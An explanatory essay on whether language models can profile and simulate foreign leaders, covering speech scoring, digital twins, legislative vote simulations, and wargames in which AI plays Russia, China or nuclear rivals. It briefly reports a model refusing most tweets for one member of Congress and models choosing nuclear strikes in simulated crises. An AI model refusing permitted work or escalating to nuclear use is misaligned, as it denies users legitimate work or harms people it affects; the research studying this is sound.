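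Speechwriters make it harder to infer a leader's personality from words such as "I" and "absolutely". Hermann preferred interviews and other unscripted remarks for this reason, while scholars of operational codes have mostly used prepared speeches. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) cites research that found significant differences between Trump's written messages and his spontaneous language. One argument for using prepared speeches is that the leader approves them, and that a government's considered position may be a better guide to its policy than an offhand remark. This argument works better for political beliefs than for personality, since a president can endorse a paragraph without sharing its writer's temperament.

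A leader also talks differently to different audiences. Scholars have compared public and private remarks where they could, and Breuning writes that several such studies support the method, though the question remains unsettled. One of them is Gregory Marfleet's analysis of Kennedy, who secretly taped his private discussions during the Cuban missile crisis. White cites the same work as evidence that beliefs can change in a crisis. Both may be right, but analysts today have no such tapes of Putin or Xi, so they have to assume that these men's public remarks also reflect their private ones.

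Most of this research also uses English texts, whether or not the leader spoke English. The Russian verb *predupredit'* can mean "warn" or "forestall", and a translator has to pick one before the program scores the sentence. Breuning reports that scholars have begun building coding schemes for other languages. The Kremlin publishes its transcripts in both Russian and English, and *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (2026) is, as far as its compilers know, the first comprehensive collection of both versions. Researchers could use it to score Putin's speeches in each language and compare the results.

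### Whether the scores predict conflict

The best evidence for trait scores comes from comparing many leaders. According to White, Jonathan Keller studied 39 democratic leaders and 147 foreign policy outcomes in 2005. He used the traits to divide the leaders into those who challenge constraints and those who respect them, and found that the challengers were more likely to use violence. The effective sample is smaller than 147, because several outcomes often belong to the same leader. The study also excludes autocrats. Cooper Drury found in 2000 that US presidents with more conflictual beliefs were more likely to impose economic sanctions.

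*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) coded every American case in a standard dataset of international crises. After allowing for structural factors such as the difference in power between the two sides, it found that leaders' traits, the way they organised their advisers and the political context helped to explain how severe American violence was. This suggests that who is president matters, but the result does not separate personality from advisers and politics, and it covers only one country.

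A different approach avoids speeches. *Introducing the LEAD Dataset* describes records of the childhood, education, military service and earlier jobs of more than 2,000 heads of state who held power between 1875 and 2004. Speechwriters can't alter these facts because they were fixed before the leader took office. Breuning quotes Michael Horowitz and colleagues as concluding from work of this kind that heads of state are "not simply interchangeable". That conclusion is about averages over more than a century, so an analyst might learn from a leader's army career that he belongs to a more warlike group than most, but not what he will do about a particular blockade.

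Both findings count against the view that any leader in the same position would have acted alike, and the case for leader simulations depends on that view being wrong. But because these studies explain conflicts that had already happened, they do not show that the scores would have helped an analyst forecast a particular decision. Breuning considers it a weakness of both methods that so few researchers have used the scores to explain behaviour rather than just describe leaders.

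Scores that change over time pose a harder problem. Early scholars of operational codes assumed that a leader's beliefs were generally stable, but research that White cites found that George W. Bush's scores moved sharply from cooperative to hostile after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two other scholars found that Anwar Sadat's core beliefs changed through experience, which may have contributed to his decision to visit Jerusalem. Personality seems steadier. A study of three Turkish leaders who served as both prime minister and president found that most of their traits stayed fairly stable across the two jobs, though their attention moved from solving problems to building relationships.

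Advocates can fairly answer that a good measure should change when the leader does, but this makes forecasting harder. A score taken on 10 September 2001 would have misdescribed Bush two days later. Conceptual complexity is especially hard to interpret as a trait because researchers also use it as a warning sign. According to Breuning, the complexity of language varies systematically in international crises and before surprise attacks. If a leader's speeches suddenly become simpler, he may be preparing for war, or he may just be a simple talker who has been giving more interviews.

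Analysts need a lot of text to tell these apart. *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* (Schafer and Lambert 2022) introduced the largest public collection of scores, which covers both methods and draws on more than 54 million words. Schafer and Lambert warn that any score based on fewer than 4,000 words is unreliable, and recommend pooling speeches. With that minimum, they could score 130 leaders from 34 countries over their whole careers, or 561 single years of a leader's time in office. A year is a sensible unit for comparing presidents but too long for tracking change within a crisis such as the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days. Pooling enough text for a reliable score may average away the change an analyst is looking for, but if the analyst uses only this week's speeches, an apparent change may be noise.

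### Language models as coders

Counting programs are consistent, but they recognise only words and simple sentence patterns, so they have difficulty with irony or with a threat that contains no threatening verb. Language models can take the whole passage into account, and researchers have spent the past two years comparing their judgments with those of people.

In *Populism Meets AI* (2025), Jung, Chatterley and colleagues asked language models to grade speeches for populism, meaning talk that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. They gave the models the material used to train human graders, including ten example speeches with scores from 0 (Tony Blair) to 2 (Evo Morales of Bolivia). Each model then graded 12 speeches from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro five times. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed most closely with the human graders. Most of the models scored speeches with almost no populism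 too high and the most populist ones too low, but they ranked the kinds of speech in the right order.

Agreement is also high in larger studies of party politics. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026), models' estimates of positions on six policy dimensions, such as immigration, typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from a rerun three months later correlated above 0.95 with the originals. Policy positions are easier to read from a text than distrust or a sense of control, because politicians usually want people to know their positions.

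Coding who did what to whom is closer to the verb method. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tested how well four small open models could sort political events under fifteen labels, from "agree" to "assault". When the software looked up the definitions and examples most relevant to each sentence, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.67 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. On a different dataset with only two labels, they scored between 0.77 and 0.85. Stronger models would probably do better.

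Even a modest rate of misreading positive acts as negative, and negative as positive, pulls every leader's score towards zero, much as the populism scores drifted towards the middle. The leader in the earlier example faced 30 positive and 70 negative acts by others. If the model misreads 15 per cent of each kind, it will count 36 positive and 64 negative acts, and friendliness will come out at -0.28 instead of -0.40. An analyst can largely correct for this by having the same model score the norming group. The correction fails if the model makes more mistakes in Russian than in English, since a Russian leader would then look milder than he is.

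Older programs such as Profiler Plus give a verb the same value whoever speaks it, but a language model may also recognise a speech as Putin's and score his reputation rather than the text. Researchers could test for this by removing names and places and checking whether the scores change. Such bias would matter a great deal to anyone who put the scores into a persona prompt, because the prompt would present the model's existing associations with the leader as a measurement.

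### Reading Putin's red lines

In March 2026, Adam Stulberg of Georgia Tech and Stephan De Spiegeleire of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) presented the most ambitious use of language models on a leader's words, which concerns Russian threats over Ukraine. The work is part of RuBase, which HCSS's *Russia Knowledge Database* describes as a multi-year programme to understand Russia's behaviour abroad from Russian-language sources. Western analysts disagree about whether Moscow's talk of "red lines" is bluff, a real warning, or pressure that leaves room for a deal. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire think all three readings may be mirror-imaging, because they assume that Russia uses threats as Western strategists would.

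Georgia Tech's *Applying AI to Decipher Putin’s Red Lines* draws on about 250,000 documents from 36 official Russian sources, including Telegram channels and the Kremlin's website. A language model picked out passages that might contain a red line or a nuclear threat and classified them on about 30 dimensions, such as target and intensity, while researchers checked its work. This left 1,924 red-line statements and 357 nuclear threats. The team combined these with about 30 other datasets on the war, such as military aid and territorial control, and trained a neural network on 210 weekly snapshots to look for patterns over time.

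Stulberg and De Spiegeleire found that red-line statements overwhelmingly follow Western actions. Nuclear threats instead track Ukrainian military action, particularly attacks on Russian territory, and seem to carry more weight. They also describe a cycle in which the West sends aid, Moscow issues a warning, Western media amplify it, and Western governments send more aid. They give 99.9 per cent confidence that the red-line statements are reactive, which means that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the timing. It does not show whether the warnings are sincere, because a government that meant them might also issue them just after a provocation, to prevent the next one.

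The claim that the threats are self-defeating is less well supported. A dataset of aid packages records the weapons that governments sent, but not those they held back. Stulberg himself writes in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (2026) that Putin's first threats prompted Western restraint in 2022, amid fear that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon against Ukraine's counter-offensive. If the threats delayed tanks or missiles by several months, they helped Moscow even though aid eventually increased.

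Other researchers can check parts of this work against *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, a collection published by the German institute SWP that covers nuclear signals from both Russia and the West, including actions as well as statements. Any speeches the two teams classify differently would show where the coding depends on judgment.

RuBase's organisers also want to use their red-lines analysis for prediction. The programme for a Paris workshop in March lists this as the last step, after collecting statements, classifying them and linking them to behaviour (RuBase, 2026). The past four years are a poor guide to whether Putin will carry out a nuclear threat. Stulberg points out that Ukraine now strikes deep inside Russia and has hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, which may make Russian threats more credible than they were. The project has 357 nuclear threats to learn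 from but no nuclear strike, so it has no example of how Putin talks when he intends to carry out a threat.

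## Do the simulations behave like the person?

A speech score describes how a leader talks, but a simulation has to answer questions the leader may never have faced. Researchers can directly measure how closely a simulation matches a person only if that person will answer the same questions or makes choices in public, so the best evidence comes from volunteers and legislators. For foreign governments, researchers have had to ask experts whether a simulation looks right.

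### Ordinary people

The largest test used a panel of ordinary Americans. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a digital twin of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning, spending and background. Answering them took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers then put the same questions to the people and their twins in 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods.

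The twins' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, where 100 per cent means choosing the same point on the scale as the person every time. But answers chosen at random scored 63 per cent, and people from the same panel who answered a different set of questions twice scored only about 82 per cent against their own earlier answers. Twins given just 14 basic facts, such as a person's age, education and party, did almost as well as twins given all 500 answers, and the small difference could easily be chance.

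The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. It averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation, so it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The extra answers did raise the correlation. On a question about feeling a lack of control, it rose from 0.11 for twins with only the basic facts to 0.56 for the full twins, while accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 per cent.

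Knowing more about people can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose people rate how likely they are to share an article on a scale of 1 to 7, and nearly everyone answers 3, 4 or 5. A model that always answers 4 is at most one point off for those people, so it is at least 83 per cent accurate without knowing anything about them. To do better, it has to work out who would say 3 and who would say 5, and most of the 500 answers probably have little bearing on that. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so even when a twin's answer was on the correct side of the average, it was often too close to the average.

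More detail of the same kind would probably not have fixed this, since twins built from a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers did about as well as the others. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that people's own inconsistency also limits how closely any twin can match them, but adds that the correlations measured so far are not an upper limit for better designs.

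It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a foreign leader. A head of state leaves far more text than 500 survey answers, and a language model has already trained on much of it. Peng and colleagues also found that a conventional statistical program would have needed about 180 people's answers to each new question to match the twins' correlation. Analysts can't ask 180 leaders like Putin how they would respond to a crisis, so a tool that makes a slightly informed guess may be useful.

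Other differences make a leader harder to simulate. The panel answered privately and had little reason to lie, whereas a leader's words are mostly public and often meant to mislead. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Most heads of state are rich and educated, but few of the leaders the CIA worries about are moderates. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the version of the study published in Science Advances, adds that the twins tended to answer as a typical member of a group would and were more rational than the people they represented.

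Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used richer data to imitate one man, the study's lead author. The data were 434,085 messages exchanged over about ten years, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the messages. His friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous participants for up to ten minutes about a problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and guessed which one was him.

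Participants picked the AI over a friend pretending to be the man in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the man himself over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result is reliably different from chance. In an earlier round of games with only human players, people had identified the real friend in just 17 of 30 attempts. Since people could barely tell a friend from a human impostor in ten minutes, passing the same test is weak evidence that the AI imitated the man well. The test also measured how the man chats, whereas an analyst wants to know what a leader will decide.

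Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which people who knew the person spotted the imitations, but strangers found them much more convincing. This should worry intelligence services, because most analysts have never met the leader they study and so are closer to the strangers. In the same experiment, fine-tuning copied a person's everyday style better, while retrieving old messages did better on opinions and preferences, which matter more for intelligence work.

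### Legislators

Politicians' votes are closer to a decision. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. They gave each model a member's name, age, country, national party and European political group, along with speeches about the proposal by the groups' representatives, from which they had removed names and parties. The model then voted for or against the proposal or abstained.

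The best model, a large version of Meta's Llama 3, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, which averages the F1 for each type of vote and gives common types more weight. But members voted "for" 77 per cent of the time, so a program that always guessed "for" would score 0.666. Kreutner and colleagues then gave a smaller version of the model different descriptions of members to see which facts improved its predictions.

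| What the small model knew about the member | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess "for") | 0.666 |
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all other facts | 0.728 |

Once the models had a member's party, the other facts hardly improved their predictions. This is realistic, since political scientists think a member's national party is the strongest influence on their vote. The models also predicted some rebellion, though slightly less than really happens. But the scores give little evidence that the models captured anything personal about the members.

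A foreign president's equivalent of the party line is the country's settled policy. Any Russian president would probably object to NATO troops in Ukraine, so a simulation based only on the office could predict that objection. A leader simulation is useful for decisions that depend on the person, and the parliamentary scores mostly don't test those.

Crisis decisions are also harder to predict than routine votes. A member of the European Parliament chooses between three answers after hearing the arguments, and similar proposals have usually come up before. Even so, the best model almost never predicted an abstention. Only 6 per cent of votes were abstentions, so missing them all lowers the weighted score by little more than 0.06. In a crisis, the rare choice is the one that matters, and a program that always predicted "no attack" would be right nearly every time but would never warn of a war.

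The same large model simulated members of the centre-left and liberal groups best and did worst on the far left and the right. When given no persona, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, which is closest to how the centre-left and liberal groups vote. In another test, the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite case. The simulated radicals changed their votes much more often than the simulated centrists, who mostly kept theirs. The researchers caution that other differences between the speeches, such as length, may have played a part.

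If the same weakness affects leader simulations, it will be worst for the leaders that analysts most want to understand. A simulated Putin or Kim Jong Un would be easy to talk out of his views, and his answers would depend heavily on how the analyst framed the question. An analyst could check for this by presenting the same crisis twice, with the arguments reversed the second time, and seeing whether the simulated leader changes his mind.

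In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested simulations of members of Congress on how they sound and how they vote. They had a small Llama model complete a member's real tweet from its opening characters, given one similar older tweet and an instruction naming the member. For 16 of 100 members, a classifier could tell the generated tweets from real ones no better than it could tell apart two batches of the member's real tweets.

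To predict votes, Helm and colleagues had each legislator's AI twin write tweets answering 20 questions about a bill. They then predicted each legislator's vote from the votes of those whose twins gave the most similar answers. The median accuracy over 13 bills was 0.87, compared with 0.62 when they used only the legislators' old tweets. On some bills, predicting that legislators would follow their party was more accurate. Helm and colleagues report that the twins did better where many legislators broke with their party, which counts in the method's favour.

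This method would not help much with a foreign leader in a crisis, because it requires data on how hundreds of colleagues voted on the same bill. Only one person decides whether Russia will blockade a port, so there are no other votes to learn from. The method might work for a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, where other governments face the same question at the same time.

### A simulated Russia in the Arctic

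The most detailed public test of an AI playing a real adversary took place in November 2025 at George Mason University's National Security Institute. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT played Russia, using an older OpenAI model listed in the report as ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored near Svalbard, inside the zone where Norway controls economic activity. The NATO players had to decide whether this was a civilian project or a military encroachment.

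In each of the game's five turns, the attachés had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, countries could act alone. The AI then produced a single Russian decision, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

The institute's prompt specified how the AI should decide. It gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the most weight on Putin's regime, and changed them slightly as events unfolded. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. The prompt also subtracted points for escalation, based on the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

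The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the AI's behaviour realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the Norwegian ships with armed coastguard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged video footage to make Norway look like the aggressor, and began deniable underwater operations. These moves divided the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Throughout the game, the AI kept the pressure just below open conflict, which the participants recognised as a Russian habit.

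The experts mainly complained that the AI was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, responded disproportionately or tried a private leader-to-leader approach. One expert called it logical and measured, "two attributes not always linked to the Kremlin". Another said that Russia treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the AI rarely did. Participants also found the AI's pressure predictable, because it rose step by step whatever NATO did. At one point the AI proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the UN, which did not seem to serve any Russian goal.

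Some of the errors were factual. The AI offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, but Russia sells Poland none. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. The game's report counts the AI's invented legal claims as realistic Russian coercion in one place and lists this zone as an error in another. Both could be fair, since the Russian government might well make up a legal claim, but it would do so knowingly and prepare for the objection. The game doesn't show whether the AI invented its claim as a tactic or by mistake.

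Wolfe suggests two reasons for the excessive caution. One is that language models learn from a broad mass of text and tend to give sensible, consensus answers. The other is the prompt, which rewarded caution by penalizing escalation. It had the AI act as a coordinated state under Putin but left out his tolerance for risk, what provokes him and how he likes to signal. It also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the corruption and poor communication that hamper real Russian operations. Almost any model given this prompt would have acted like a careful bureaucracy. Nobody tried to simulate Putin himself, so the game is weak evidence about whether such a simulation would behave like him.

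Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader to the next version, with triggers such as a sharp rise in risk-taking after a humiliation. This would probably make the AI seem more Russian to the experts. But if the experts believe that humiliation makes Putin reckless, and the builder writes that into the prompt, their approval will only show that the AI behaves as their theory predicts. That theory could also be wrong. If the psychiatrist Kenneth Dekleva is right that bad intelligence led Putin to invade Ukraine, giving the simulated Putin false information would matter more than making him more reckless. The game had no real Russian decisions to check the AI against, and Wolfe acknowledges that accuracy is inherently difficult to validate.

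### Pacifists and sociopaths

A second wargame allowed a better comparison because people played it too. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advise the US president during a fictional crisis with China. In the scenario, a crowd of Chinese militia boats confronts an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they recommended what to do next. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, separately simulated teams of six playing the same game.

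Overall, the models' choices resembled the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. In the first move, both models chose to let the AI weapon select targets more often than the experts did, and GPT-3.5 also chose more often to let it fire by itself. GPT-4 is the more capable model but matched the experts on fewer actions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate people more closely.

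Lamparth's team also varied the simulated players' backgrounds, including age, gender and profession, and found no significant effect on any action. They then described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, and again found no significant difference in either move for either model. A larger version of the study, with 214 experts and the newer GPT-4o, had the same result.

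No other result in the research is as damaging to leader simulations. A persona prompt for a real leader consists largely of descriptions of character, and most are subtler than "sociopath". If a model ignores the extreme description, it is unlikely to respond to a note that a president distrusts his generals. Snow Globe's hawks and doves behaved differently, but their prompts included their goals, and Snow Globe's personalised assistants were very similar.

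The game's design may explain part of the result. One model wrote the whole conversation for all six players, and the simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they must argue, a pattern the researchers called "farcical harmony". Every team also had the same orders from the president: to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The models did respond to these orders, and GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added them to the briefing. Such orders may have outweighed a line about someone's personality. In a simulation of one leader with no orders from above, personality would have more influence on decisions.

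Both models also chose more aggressive actions when they wrote out a discussion first than when they gave the team's decision directly. With a discussion, they came closer to the experts' level of aggression but chose more actions than the experts did. Someone building a simulated Xi would have to decide whether the model writes out a discussion with his advisers before answering, and this technical choice could make the simulation more or less aggressive.

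### One leader, several models

The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of leader. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on subjects such as the economy and human rights. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, xAI's Grok, the French Mistral and the Chinese DeepSeek. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky favourably and Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. The three Western models also rated Xi Jinping unfavourably. DeepSeek rated him higher, especially when asked in simplified Chinese, though still below Macron.

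Chang and colleagues describe two sources of such differences, the training text and the restrictions that developers add. DeepSeek's training text was 46 per cent English, which may be why it rated Western leaders fairly favourably. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, but its final answer did not mention them.

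These were opinions about leaders, and the study did not ask any model to impersonate one. Still, a model with a low opinion of Putin could easily portray him as a villain, and one that avoids the subject of Taiwan would simulate Xi poorly in a Taiwan crisis. Analysts could guard against this by putting the same questions to several models playing the same leader. If the answers differ, the difference comes from the models. Agreement would be less informative, because the models learned from many of the same texts.

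*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models play the states in a dispute over Greenland, gives a useful rule for reading such results. A phrase like "Russia as a spoiler" describes only what a given model did with the Russia prompt, not Russia itself, and the paper states that "LLMs are not real leaders". The models' choices also have no human baseline, because no people have played the same game.

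### What newer models could fix

Four things could make simulations behave like a typical leader, and better models would help with some more than others. One is that a model trained to predict likely words drifts towards the average answer. Models have improved quickly on this problem. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick which of four replies a particular person or fictional character had given, based on that individual's earlier words. Guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored 47.5 per cent, GPT-5 71.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 76.2. On a smaller set that people also tried, the majority of human judges chose correctly 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5 60 per cent.

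Current models are stronger than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results from those models probably understate what a simulation can do now. But recognising a person's reply is easier than writing it. When GPT-5 wrote the reply itself, a GPT-5 judge found it the best match for the person in fewer than half of cases. The models in *TwinVoice* were best at matching vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and remembering facts from the person's past.

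Safety tuning is the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and stay polite. In the Congress study, the model refused to write some tweets because they might defame or harass people. This hardly mattered for most members, but for one the model refused 95 of 100 tweets, leaving only five to judge the twin by. Safety tuning could also explain why the AI Russia never made a nuclear threat, though the escalation penalty is a simpler explanation. A newer model will not necessarily refuse less, because its developer decides how much it refuses. An intelligence service could train a version that makes threats freely, but it would still have to know when the real leader makes them.

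Builders can fix much of this themselves by changing the prompt. The George Mason institute could replay its game without the escalation penalty, then with a profile of Putin, then with a current model, and have experts rate the transcripts without knowing which was which. If removing the penalty produced the missing brinkmanship, the prompt caused the original problem. But a longer profile may not help. In the European Parliament study, the larger models predicted votes slightly better from a short list of facts than from a summary of the member's Wikipedia article.

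Builders should also be careful about letting a language model write the profile. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million fictional Americans and simulated their votes and opinions. The more of each description a model had written, the further the simulated opinions moved from real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 election, the Democrats won every state when the most detailed personas were used. The drift appeared with every model the researchers used. A model has less to invent about a famous leader than about an imaginary voter. But nobody knows exactly what would humiliate Xi or how much risk he would accept over Taiwan, and a model asked for a profile will fill those gaps with something plausible.

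Thin data is the problem newer models are least able to solve. A better model can get more out of the evidence about a leader, but it cannot supply private conversations that nobody recorded or choices the leader has not yet had to make. One way to improve a simulation is to correct it against real answers, as *SYN-DIGITS*, a method presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, does by adjusting the output of any simulator to fit how real people responded. An intelligence service could try the same with a leader's routine decisions, such as UN votes and replies to sanctions, of which there may be hundreds. Whether the correction also held in a crisis would depend on the leader behaving as he does in ordinary times. If analysts were sure he would, they could rely largely on his record and would have little need for a simulation.

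## Do the simulations forecast what leaders do in crises?

The experts who watched the AI Russia in the Arctic game could judge whether it sounded Russian, but not whether it would have predicted Russia's moves. A forecaster who imitates Russia poorly might still be right about most of what it does. Testing a simulation as a forecaster requires recording its predictions in advance and scoring them against what happens.

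### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities they gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 per cent forecast for an event that happened is off by 0.3, which squared is 0.09. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose ten crises occur and two of them escalate.

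| Forecaster | Probability given to the two that escalated | Probability given to the other eight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast every time | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Simulation A | 60% | 30% | 0.104 |
| Simulation B | 5% | 5% | 0.18 |

Simulation A's score is the sum of two errors of 0.4 squared and eight errors of 0.3 squared, divided by ten. Simulation B predicted calm every time and was right in eight of the ten crises. But it put the chance of escalation near zero in the two crises that escalated, so it scores worse than a forecaster who gives every crisis a 20 per cent chance. Simulation A raised eight mild false alarms but still scores best, because it gave higher probabilities to the crises that escalated.

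The constant 20 per cent is the base rate, and a Brier score means little without one for comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, notes that a low score alone does not establish how much useful information a model extracted from a particular question. The problem is severe for rare events. If one crisis in a hundred ends in war, a simulation that never predicts war scores 0.01, which looks excellent, but forecasting a 1 per cent chance every time scores slightly better, at 0.0099.

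The base rate in the example has the unfair advantage of hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand that exactly two of these ten crises would escalate. A real forecaster has to estimate it from earlier crises and decide which of them are comparable.

Ten crises are also far too few to show whether a simulation forecasts better than the base rate. If one crisis that Simulation A gave a 60 per cent chance of escalating had not escalated, and one that it gave a 30 per cent chance had, its score would have been 0.164, slightly worse than the base rate's.

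### Simulated wars and remembered ones

The share of simulation runs that end in war describes how the software behaves with one set of instructions. Snow Globe's two hawks went to war in 14 of 20 runs, but this does not mean that two real hawkish leaders would have a 70 per cent chance of war. The share can also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the crisis, such as the number of moves in a game. If each move carries a 10 per cent chance of war, a game of three moves will end in war 27 per cent of the time and a game of twelve moves 72 per cent of the time.

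Running a simulation more times does not show how well it matches what leaders do. After 500 runs, an analyst would know how often the software produces a given outcome to within about four percentage points, but that rate could still differ from the real one by 5 points or 50.

An analyst could turn the share of simulated runs that escalate into a probability by running the simulation on many real crises before they end, then comparing the results with what happened. If only two in ten crises with a share near 70 per cent escalated, the analyst would treat a 70 per cent share as a 20 per cent chance of escalation. A simulation that exaggerates the danger in every crisis could still be useful if it ranks the crises in roughly the right order. But the analyst would need dozens of finished crises to work this out.

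Hundreds of past crises could be used to test the simulations, but language models' training data includes accounts of them. If a simulated Khrushchev agrees on 28 October 1962 to remove his missiles, that does not show the model can forecast, because it could have learned the outcome from any textbook. Changing the names does little to prevent this, since a superpower that finds its rival's missiles on a nearby island is easy to recognise. The person who writes the persona prompt also knows how the crisis ended, and may stress the traits that seem to explain it.

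Forecasting researchers have run into the same problem. Several papers have tested language models on questions whose answers were already known and claimed that the models beat the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, cautions against treating these results as proof, because such tests are prone to error and many of the papers acknowledge problems with leaked information. For example, a model that searches the web for background may find an article that reveals the outcome. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that asking about events that have not happened yet avoids such leaks.

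### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models predict an adversary's next move in a simulated nuclear crisis. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers in 1962.

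Payne's leaders were fictional. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and afraid of looking weak after early setbacks abroad. Premier Beta rose from humble origins, likes dramatic gestures and keeps his opponents guessing. Payne based their countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962, and the two men obviously resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. But each model was predicting the behavior of another model rather than that of a person.

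Each turn had three stages. A model first assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next action and rated its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models received descriptions of the options but not Payne's scores for them, which ranged from -95 to 1,000.

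| Model | Average error of its forecasts | Forecasts within 50 points of the actual move | Typical direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | Expected too little escalation |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | Expected too much escalation |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale makes them look more accurate than they are. A formal diplomatic protest scores 3 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so an average error of 85 points is larger than the gap between them. A model that expected border incursions, which score 50, and met a full-scale assault was still within 50 points. Payne also gives no simple benchmark, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, which might do well in a game where the opponent often repeats itself.

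The models made their worst forecasting errors when circumstances changed. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Its opponents had seen it hold back earlier in the same game and expected it to continue. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of crying wolf might conceal a real strike, then forecast restraint anyway. The CIA's estimators made a similar mistake about Khrushchev in September 1962.

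The models' threats seldom seemed to work. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear actions, including signals. After actual nuclear use, they did so 18 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 per cent by another. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

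Payne also concludes that credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played itself, each side found the other's threats highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 was just as credible when it played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The two games suggest that what opponents believe a player will do matters more than how strongly they believe it. Opponents believed that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, and several took advantage of it.

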